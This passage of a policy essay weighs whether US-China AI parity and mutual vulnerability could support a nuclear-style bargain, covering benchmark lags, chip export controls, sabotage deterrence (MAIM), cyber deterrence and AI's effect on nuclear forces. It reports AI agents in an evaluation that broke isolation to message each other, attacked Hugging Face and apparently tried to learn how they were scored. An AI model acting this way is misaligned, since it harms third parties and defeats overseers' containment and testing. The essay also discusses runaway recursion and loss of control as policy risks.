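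An index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests), then showed the American lead growing. In August, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai scored 60 against 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In late November, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026). The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis had changed its method in between and added tests on which Chinese models did worse. But American companies had also released stronger models, and the November gap of 18 points is large even without a comparison to August.

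Model rankings change quickly even when the ranking method stays the same. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the same index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

### How many months behind

Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of arbitrary scales. The lag is the time between the release of a Chinese model and the release of the earlier American model that performed at the same level.

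The research organisation Epoch AI measures the gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. The newest models in this estimate date from December 2025.

Epoch AI's more recent figure of four months, from May 2026, measures how far open-weight models have trailed closed ones since January, though people often quote it as the Chinese lag. The two are related because the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's data was Chinese. That model, Kimi K2.6, was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts Kimi K2.6 about five months behind. The margins of error on the two scores overlap, so a difference of one month in the estimated lag means little.

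The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which runs its own tests of Chinese models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (2026) suggested that the agency probably had a political agenda, since it reported a widening gap while Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. That six-month lag is shorter than the one CAISI reported in April, which counts somewhat against the suspicion of a political agenda.

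The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyberattack skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). These figures apply only to two models and to cyber tasks.

Chinese estimates tend to be lower. Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that the gap had narrowed from two or three years to two or three months, or about one model generation. Tom's Hardware suggested a gap of up to nine months, but only if American efforts to stop Chinese firms copying American models succeed. The same article cites an Epoch comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Around six months seems the best estimate of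 the overall lag in late 2026, though it varies considerably between tasks.

### Why a short lag can be a large gap

How much six months matters depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Researchers often measure progress by the length of task a model can complete, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the gap between two countries is:

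gap = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months. A four-month lag then means a twofold difference in task length, and a seven-month lag means a difference of 2^1.75, or about 3.4 times. When the leading American model can complete a 16-hour task, a Chinese model four months behind can manage eight hours, and one seven months behind can manage a little under five.

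China's lag in months can also shrink while the gap in capability grows. If capability doubles every eight months, a seven-month lag puts China behind by a factor of 1.8. If capability then starts doubling every four months and China closes to within four months, the factor rises to 2. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz made this point in *On Kimi K3* (2026). He guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind, which he thought was fewer months than before, but with more progress in each month.

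The doubling time is uncertain. UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded its earlier trends on cyber tasks, but it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. A factor of two in task length also does not always matter in practice. If both countries' models can do a three-hour job, the American model's ability to do longer tasks adds nothing for that job.

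The gap matters more if AI speeds up AI research, because the country with the better models then improves them faster. Suppose American models start doubling every three months while Chinese models still double every four. After a year the American models have improved sixteenfold and the Chinese models eightfold, so a twofold gap has become fourfold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder. But the gap would grow this way only if Chinese research didn't speed up too, and so far Chinese companies have quickly adopted methods that work.

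A lead of a few months mattered less in nuclear weapons than it does in AI. At its pace of the late 1960s, the Soviet Union built about 117 ICBMs in seven months, equal to 11 percent of the American force. A missile could also still destroy a city after decades in its silo, however good the rival's newer missiles were. An old AI model keeps its abilities too, but some of them lose their value. For example, a model that can find flaws in software is much less useful to an attacker once defenders with a newer model have fixed those flaws. Two governments that agreed they were equal in AI therefore could not assume they would still be equal a few months later.

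### Why the measures disagree

Chinese models tend to do best on old public tests and worst on new or unfamiliar tasks. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows this pattern. The American column gives the best score among Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Test | What it covers | GLM-5.2 | Best US model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 100.0 |
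| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software (public) | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks (public) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

The mathematics test is saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. Averaging several saturated tests therefore makes the two countries look nearly equal. Public tests can also leak into training data, which inflates scores. CAISI wrote PortBench and kept it private, so no developer could train on it. But GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation for its low scores, and the difficulty of the tests probably matters more.

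American companies also train with benchmarks in mind. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), which is sympathetic to Chinese developers, says it is standard across the industry for companies to buy data for whichever tests they are behind on. It still says GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than the leading American models.

Another reason may be distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models this way, The Korea Times reported. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny this. If the claim is true, it would help explain why a model might do well on familiar questions but worse on tasks its developer never asked the stronger model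 to perform. The Decoder suggested this explanation for Kimi K3's uneven results.

Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in Arena's tests of web design code, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it well behind the best American models in cyberattacks. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so its lag doesn't make it harmless, although the simulated network had no active defenders.

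Comparisons of public releases also leave out models that companies have held back. Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public, and the model scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, well above the 40.7 scored by the best publicly released model in CAISI's assessment. A mid-2026 estimate based only on public releases would therefore have understated the American lead in cyber capability. Chinese companies hold models back as well. Z.ai, for example, delayed publishing GLM-5.3's parameters because of the cybersecurity risk.

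Computing power alone is a poor guide to how good a country's best model is, because some developers use it more efficiently than others. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It estimates 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which the American company xAI had released six months earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, 148.2 against 147.4, with about one-eighty-sixth of the training compute. Epoch labels the Grok estimate speculative, and xAI probably used its computing power less efficiently than its American rivals did. A follower can also learn from what others have published. But even if the true ratio is five times smaller, Kimi K2.5 was trained with only about one-seventeenth of the compute used for Grok 4.

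### Computing power, money and use

Computing power still limits how much a country can do with a good model. If China has one-seventh of America's total computing power, as estimated, the United States could run about seven copies of the same model for every one China runs. The extra copies could serve more customers or run more research experiments.

The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk (2026), citing Stanford. This is a poor measure of AI capacity, because a small office facility counts the same as a giant training site. Chip quality is a better one. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT should perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to specifications in Tom's Hardware. The Huawei chip has half the memory and moves data to and from it at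 about one-fifth of the speed. China can partly make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, if it can manufacture enough.

The gap in funding is just as wide. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures overstate the difference because the Chinese one probably misses much of the state funding, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). Private investment is also different from capital spending, such as what Microsoft or Alibaba pays for its own data centres.

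China does better on some measures of AI use. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, but many of them repeat fixed movements and have little to do with frontier AI. Driverless taxis are a more relevant measure. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities in 2025, while Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides that year, an average of around 210,000 a week. The true difference is smaller, because Baidu's weekly figure is an average for the year and Waymo's is a level it reached during the year.

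Many software developers use Chinese models. According to China Daily, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model in early October on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models from different companies. Much of the appeal of Chinese models is their price. GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. OpenRouter's users may be unusually sensitive to price, and these figures don't show how much ordinary firms in either country rely on frontier models.

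### What export controls do to the gap

The export controls limit Chinese companies' computing power by leaving them with fewer advanced chips for training and running models. Since 2023 the rules have also covered chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. They did not clearly cover renting chips.

Chinese companies have used advanced chips outside China by renting computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips as data centres there served Chinese customers. Some chips may also have reached China illegally. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, of diverting Nvidia chips, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

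On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced computing power. Under its main test, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centres count as one.

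An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run project might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 750 chips would need roughly seven and a half months to train a model like Kimi K2.5. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips without a licence to train a respectable model, but training would take too long for it to keep up with the frontier.

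The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting conditions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers companies that rent computing power to train models for Chinese customers. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, so it won't have its full effect until mid-February 2027.

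The US rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips may not survive in its current form. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS now appears to be claiming the power without the bill. The bureau's announcement also credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

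Supporters of controls can point to complaints from China. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, lists high-end chips among the areas where China still has to catch up. Yu Xiaohui, former head of a Chinese state research academy, says domestic chips use different software systems, which slows developers down. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. That report came within days of the new rule, so earlier restrictions, or data centres pulling out in advance, are more likely to have reduced Z.ai's access.

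Critics can reply that China narrowed the gap in model performance while the controls were getting stricter. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, American laboratories use plentiful chips to push performance as far as possible, while Chinese companies take a leaner approach. The shortage of chips probably encouraged some of that efficiency. It has also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on Huawei's chips. Controls that slow China for a few years could leave it with a stronger chip industry.

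Neither side has had a fair test, because Chinese companies could get around the controls. They closed much of the gap while they could still rent American chips in Malaysia, so their progress doesn't prove that they can do without those chips. The controls have clearly limited China's computing power more than they have held back its best models. If the November rule holds, the models released in the second half of 2027 should show how much the rented chips mattered.

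### Which kind of parity exists

China and the United States are close to parity in everyday model performance, such as conversation, school mathematics and much routine coding. For many users, a Chinese model is as good as an American one and often cheaper. The United States still leads in the most demanding work, including cyberattacks. That lead matters for a bargain because cyberattack skills are among the AI capabilities that governments fear most. The United States is also well ahead in computing power and private investment. Public tests do not measure military use, and either country could be ahead there.

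Unlike the superpowers in 1972, China and the United States do not have strengths that clearly offset each other. China leads in industrial robots and in the spread of its open models, but neither lead does much to counter an American advantage in cyber capability or computing power. The first premise of the parity argument is that the two countries are, or soon will be, roughly equal in frontier AI. They are not equal now, unless "roughly" allows for China to lag by about six months. They could become equal soon, but the trend changed direction within 2026, and Chinese developers now face tighter limits on both chips and imitation.

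## Whether AI creates mutual vulnerability like that of nuclear weapons

The second premise of the parity argument is that AI exposes each country to harm that it cannot prevent alone. Pandemics, financial crises and many other dangers do this too, and most of them have never led to anything like arms control. The superpowers showed restraint because each faced nearly certain and ruinous retaliation, controlled by a government whose weapons could survive a first strike.

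AI might make China and the United States vulnerable to each other through sabotage of AI projects, cyberattacks, or accidents.

### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known attempt to design an AI version of nuclear deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" (MAD) of the Cold War. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which nobody has yet built. Their argument has four steps:

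1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals would see this coming, and would take serious risks to prevent it.
3. They would be able to sabotage the project before it succeeded.
4. The leading state, knowing this, would hold back or negotiate.

The first step describes a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others. Hendrycks and colleagues think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and build their own successors. A country that began a recursion a few months before its rival might pull far ahead, because each generation of models would speed up work on the next. It could then design new military technology, including sensors that find the rival's missile launchers and submarines, and defences that stop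 whatever the rival fires back.

On the second step, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Recursive AI self-improvement would also frighten other states, including allies, because the country running it might lose control of the result.

The third step depends on how exposed AI development is today to spying and sabotage. Frontier training needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have poor security. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible measures of increasing severity, from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. A rival would start with the milder measures, so the leading state would get some warning before the conflict escalated.

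Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone plans for it. They recommend that governments make these threats less dangerous by discussing which projects they could not tolerate, building data centres away from cities, and not protecting the centres so heavily that a rival sees it as preparation for a bid for dominance.

Under MAD, a state retaliates after an attack, whereas under MAIM it acts before its rival has attacked anyone, to stop the rival from acquiring a capability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. But Iran is a poor guide to a US-China contest because it is much weaker than the United States and has no nuclear weapons. A closer precedent is from 1964, when China had not yet tested a bomb and the Johnson administration considered attacking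 its nuclear sites but decided against it. Washington also left the Soviet programme alone while the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Governments have tolerated some very threatening projects, although a defender of MAIM could answer that no country could expect world domination from its first atomic bomb.

### Objections to MAIM

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, doubt that a lead in AI would let one country dominate the other. They suggest that AI may keep improving at a pace that lets a follower stay close behind, that China could steal an American model if it failed to build its own, and that nuclear forces could probably survive an early superintelligence. A country that can still destroy its rival's cities has not been dominated, even if its rival has better AI.

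The usual reply is that even a short lag could become a large gap in capability during a recursion. That depends on whether a recursion would accelerate research that much, and nobody has run one. A defender of MAIM who replied beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded that states would have less incentive to sabotage each other if they were confident the gap would stay small. So lasting parity would remove much of the reason for MAIM, which is mainly about what happens when parity breaks down or looks as if it might.

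Another criticism is that each side may not be able to see the other's progress clearly. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms, which may matter just as much, are not. American officials of both parties said they were surprised when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, a strong model that had needed relatively few resources. Work spread over many laboratories is even harder to monitor. A spy who can monitor a rival's research can usually steal it too, so the rival may treat monitoring as theft.

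Arnold describes two ways Washington could misjudge China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new type of model until China had an unbeatable lead. If each government knows the other could make the first mistake, it may decide to strike before the other does.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that talks and inspections would improve matters. This is a fair defence of their recommendations, but it gives less support to the prediction that mutual fear of sabotage will keep the peace, because that peace would then depend on openness the two governments do not yet have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt frontier development,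 also treats detection as a central condition. In its *Refining MAIM* (2025), the key assumption is that there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time.

Sabotage might also fail. A state can rebuild a data centre or spread training over several sites, but it cannot undo a nuclear strike on a city. Even successful sabotage may be too mild a punishment to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Nuclear deterrence does not have this problem, because a country that attacks loses cities it would otherwise have kept.

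Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But this would do more to slow the rival's project and raise its cost than to deter it.

The two governments also have no obvious line that would trigger sabotage. A missile launch is a single event that both sides would recognise, whereas a country can approach superintelligence through many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, in which a large number of AI systems design the next generation without human help. They add that vague threats can work too, as when American generals suggest that a sufficiently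 destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response but don't say how destructive it would have to be.

A vague line is less of a problem when everyone can recognise an extreme violation, such as a blackout across a continent. It is harder to tell when automation of research has crossed a line, because AI can take over a tenth of the work, then a third, then nearly all of it, and a company's own managers may disagree about the share. MIRI's David Abecassis also warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case a rival would learn about it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years.

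The most serious objection is that the threat of sabotage may not be believable. The US nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to some severe cyberattacks. A Chinese leader who ordered the sabotage of an American AI project would therefore risk nuclear war to prevent something that might never happen. Wildeford and Delaney think such a leader might well prefer to accept the risk of American superintelligence. If so, the threat of sabotage would not deter the United States from racing, because American nuclear weapons would deter China from carrying it out.

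In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney later estimated how likely each step of the argument was. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's guesses, but they illustrate how an argument can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each step is more likely than not.

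### Exposed data centres and the lessons of the Cold War

Under MAIM, both countries would leave their data centres open to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union left their cities open to attack under the ABM Treaty. The cities were hostages in Schelling's sense, and hostages keep the peace only if neither side gains by destroying them. Neither superpower could make itself safer by destroying the other's cities, because the other could still launch its missiles. But destroying a data centre in the middle of a recursion would remove the danger. Data centres would therefore give the other side a reason to strike first, as did the exposed bombers that worried Wohlstetter.

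Some analysts at RAND draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, recommends making the American AI industry and the society around it more resilient, so that the country could withstand a period of danger without being tempted to start a war. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks. Karl Mueller was one of the three RAND critics of MAIM in 2025. Another, Michael Mazarr, has since proposed his own alternative in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which favours mutual restraint, assurances and resilience over threats of preventive war.

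Both camps can cite the Cold War, since the superpowers protected their missiles while leaving their cities exposed. They could do both because the silos and cities were in different places. A frontier data centre might run hospital software, train a new model and serve the armed forces in the same week, so a government can't easily protect the centre's peaceful uses while leaving its dangerous ones exposed.

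Sabotage is therefore less certain than nuclear retaliation, and less severe unless it escalates into war. Governments would control most of it. A state would keep its missiles whatever the other side did first, but it could lose covert access to a rival's networks after a single security upgrade. The threat of sabotage also does not depend on parity. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has less hope of competing.

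### Whether equal cyber capability deters

AI might create mutual vulnerability through cyberattacks, even without superintelligence. If Chinese models caught up with American ones at finding and exploiting software flaws, each country could threaten the other's power grid, ports and hospitals.

A threat deters an attacker only if the attacker expects to suffer for the attack. Suppose a government values the gain from a cyberattack at 10 and would lose 30 if the victim retaliated. If the victim is sure to identify the attacker, the attack is a bad idea. If the government thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of being identified, its expected loss is 7.5, and the attack looks worthwhile. Doubling both countries' offensive power doubles the gain to 20 and the expected loss to 15, so the attack still looks worthwhile. Equal capability therefore does not deter by itself, because deterrence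 also depends on the chance of identification and on whatever else the victim can do in response.

AI could make it harder to identify an attacker. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced systems to imitate the coding style and working habits of another country's hackers. That would help attackers avoid blame and let a third party provoke a conflict between China and the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI will also give criminals and terrorists abilities that only states used to have, which would add more suspects. But investigators can use AI too, and in a crisis they may not need it. If California lost power during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, Washington would not wait long for forensic evidence. Doubt about the attacker's identity matters most in peacetime and for smaller attacks.

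Many cyber weapons stop working once the defender repairs a flaw, which also makes them hard to use as threats. A government can test a nuclear weapon publicly and still have a usable arsenal, but if it shows a rival how it would break into a power station, the rival will fix the flaw. It therefore has to keep its best cyber weapons secret, and they do little to deter a rival that doesn't know about them. A first strike would not wipe out a cyber arsenal, because a government can keep copies of its code where nobody can destroy them, but an ordinary software update might.

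If both countries have equally good models, they will tend to find the same flaws in widely used programs. A government that is saving a flaw for later use is then under pressure to act early, because its rival may soon repair the flaw or use it first. Defenders can also use these models to find and fix flaws in their own software before it is attacked. Whether attack or defence benefits more may depend on how quickly people install the repairs. Hendrycks and colleagues point to "patch lag" in critical infrastructure, where operators may leave known flaws in place for years because they cannot shut the equipment down or because its manufacturer no longer exists. Water treatment plants could therefore remain easy targets even if software companies became much safer.

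Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American power grid, which no rival has taken down, as evidence that cyber deterrence works. But rivals may have held back for other reasons. China and the United States have not been at war, and a country that attacked the grid would have to consider retaliation by missile as well as by cyberattack. In February 2024, American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into energy, water and transport networks so that they could disrupt them in a future conflict. China denied this. If the agencies were right, deterrence had not stopped China from preparing an attack, and may only have discouraged it from carrying one out.

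A cyberattack that caused a long winter blackout would kill people, and an attack on several systems at once could do damage that nobody has planned for. The harm would still be less certain and easier to repair than that of a nuclear strike. To the extent that major cyberattacks are deterred, the deterrent is probably the victim's whole range of possible responses, up to nuclear weapons. China and the United States had those responses long before their AI models were close in ability.

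### Accidents that nobody commands

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The following month, the research organisation METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

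Neither government ordered the breach, and neither could have called it off in return for a concession. A state that deters a rival in effect promises to do harm if the rival crosses a line and to refrain if it doesn't, so it must control whether the harm happens. Beijing cannot promise to prevent an accident at an American company, and Washington has no reason to think that restraint towards China will prevent one. Such an accident may be as frightening as an attack, but governments usually respond to accidental risks by trying to reduce them.

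Rivals can still have good reason to reduce a hazard together. In September 1971, Washington and Moscow agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. This was worthwhile for both even though neither had to limit its arsenal. The agreement did rest partly on deterrence, because part of the danger was that one side would mistake the other's accident for an attack and retaliate. A runaway AI agent might cause the same confusion if it attacked a Chinese network from an American data centre.

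RAND researcher Brian Jackson expects damaging incidents to become more common as companies and governments give AI agents more to do. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), he argues that such incidents may become persistent, and that AI's value to a country will depend on the benefits left after subtracting the losses from accidents and misuse. On that view, each government should want better safety at home even if its rival does nothing.

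This weakens the case for a bargain slightly. The United States can regulate American laboratories to make accidents there less likely, and it does not need China's permission. It needs China's help with risks that start in Chinese laboratories and cross borders. Each government may also hope that the other will take precautions while it carries on as before, and may not see an accident that mainly hurts its rival as a shared problem. The common interest is greatest in preventing the worst accidents, such as losing control of a system that could spread through networks in both countries.

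A state could still use threats to make a rival more careful. MAIM is partly meant to do this, since a reckless attempt at superintelligence would endanger everyone. But a threat could only influence the people taking the risk, not deter the accident itself. A government that did not believe its project was dangerous would also see the threat as its rival's excuse to hold it back.

### How AI could weaken nuclear deterrence

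China and the United States are already vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. AI might make one side less vulnerable by helping it find the weapons the other would need to retaliate.

A country can protect its missiles by moving them around on trucks. Suppose a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and an incoming missile takes half an hour to arrive. If the attacker's image is three hours old when it fires, the launcher could be anywhere within 140 kilometres of where the image showed it by the time the missile lands, an area of about 62,000 square kilometres. If AI sorted through satellite images fast enough to cut the delay to 15 minutes, the launcher could be no more than 30 kilometres away, and the area would fall to about 2,800 square kilometres. That is still too large for a single warhead to cover, but an attacker that could keep tracking the launcher while its missile was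 in flight would not need to search for it.

The attacker would also have to find nearly everything. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, ten would survive, and if the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is about one in 38,000. If AI raised the chance for each launcher to 99 percent, only one would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would rise to more than one in three. Missile defences might then stop the survivor. In practice, the outcomes would not be independent, because a flaw in how a country hides one launcher might reveal the others too. Delaney thinks that even an early superintelligence would probably leave an adversary with dozens of usable warheads, but a government with a small arsenal may not want to rely on that estimate.

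Chinese scholars have worried for some time that AI could make nuclear retaliation less credible. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), which surveyed Chinese writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a 2018 report by two scholars at Tsinghua University. They argued that this loss of credibility could be destabilizing even if AI did not eliminate a country's nuclear forces. In their account, better American reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track and target mobile launchers. Leaders who doubted that their forces would survive might feel pressure to attack first, or build more dangerous weapons to compensate.

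The Tsinghua paper also suggested that a defender could respond by attacking the enemy's sensors, deceiving them, or using AI to generate false data. Each of these could protect a retaliatory force but also make a crisis worse. If American satellites stopped working during a confrontation over Taiwan, Washington might not be able to tell whether China was protecting its missiles or preparing to launch them.

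Other Chinese assessments are more hopeful, including some in the same report. It argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more reliable information about a rival they do not trust, and that a country can preserve its ability to retaliate by strengthening its missile silos. Saalman cites an academic at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce the risk of misjudgement. On this view, the effect of AI depends on whether it mainly helps a government see an attack coming or carry one out.

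SIPRI's study is recent, but the worry about launchers comes from a 2018 report that predates today's AI models by years. That report is evidence of what Chinese scholars feared, not of what American forces can do, and Saalman warns that Chinese analyses draw heavily on Western writing and American technology. Still, official statements suggest that the Chinese government takes the survival of its nuclear forces seriously. China's November 2025 arms control white paper lists early warning, rapid response and the ability to penetrate missile defences among its nuclear aims, and repeats its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that keeps that pledge needs forces that can survive a nuclear attack and then respond.

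How China handles its warheads in peacetime adds to the problem. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals, believes that China normally keeps most of them in storage. He estimates that only about 34 were on missiles in January 2026, but calls this figure very uncertain (Kristensen 2026). Storage lowers the risk of an accident or an unauthorised launch, but in a crisis China would have to move warheads to launchers. American analysts might detect those movements with AI-assisted surveillance and mistake a precaution for preparation for an attack.

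Missile submarines can survive a first strike if they stay hidden. Hendrycks and colleagues raise the possibility of a "transparent ocean", in which AI combines faint signals from many sensors to locate submarines. Seawater blocks light and radio waves within a short distance, and AI cannot recover a signal that the sensors did not record, so progress would require more and better sensors as well as better AI. China can also make the search harder by using longer-range missiles, which let its submarines stay closer to home, where Chinese ships and aircraft can protect them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 China fired what was probably an older JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres from a submarine. From waters near China, that range covers Hawaii and Alaska but not the rest of the United States. The Pentagon believes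 that China has replaced the JL-2 on its deployed submarines with the longer-range JL-3.

AI could also increase the danger of nuclear war even if it doesn't help find launchers. Daryl Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports arms limits. In its *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he warns that AI will leave leaders less time to decide and may present them with a narrow set of military options. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's answer over their own judgement. Kimball adds that autonomous weapons might attack nuclear infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation. He cites an Indian attack on such infrastructure during the 2025 conflict with Pakistan, though it did not lead to nuclear use.

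*Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, by the Chinese scholar Tianjiao Jiang, describes a related concern in Beijing about "cross-domain entanglement", in which new technologies blur the line between once-separate kinds of warfare. A satellite that guides conventional missiles may also warn of a nuclear attack, so disabling it could look like the start of a nuclear war. The 2024 US-Chinese statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not solve this, because a human can also decide to strike first out of fear.

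### How much of the second premise survives

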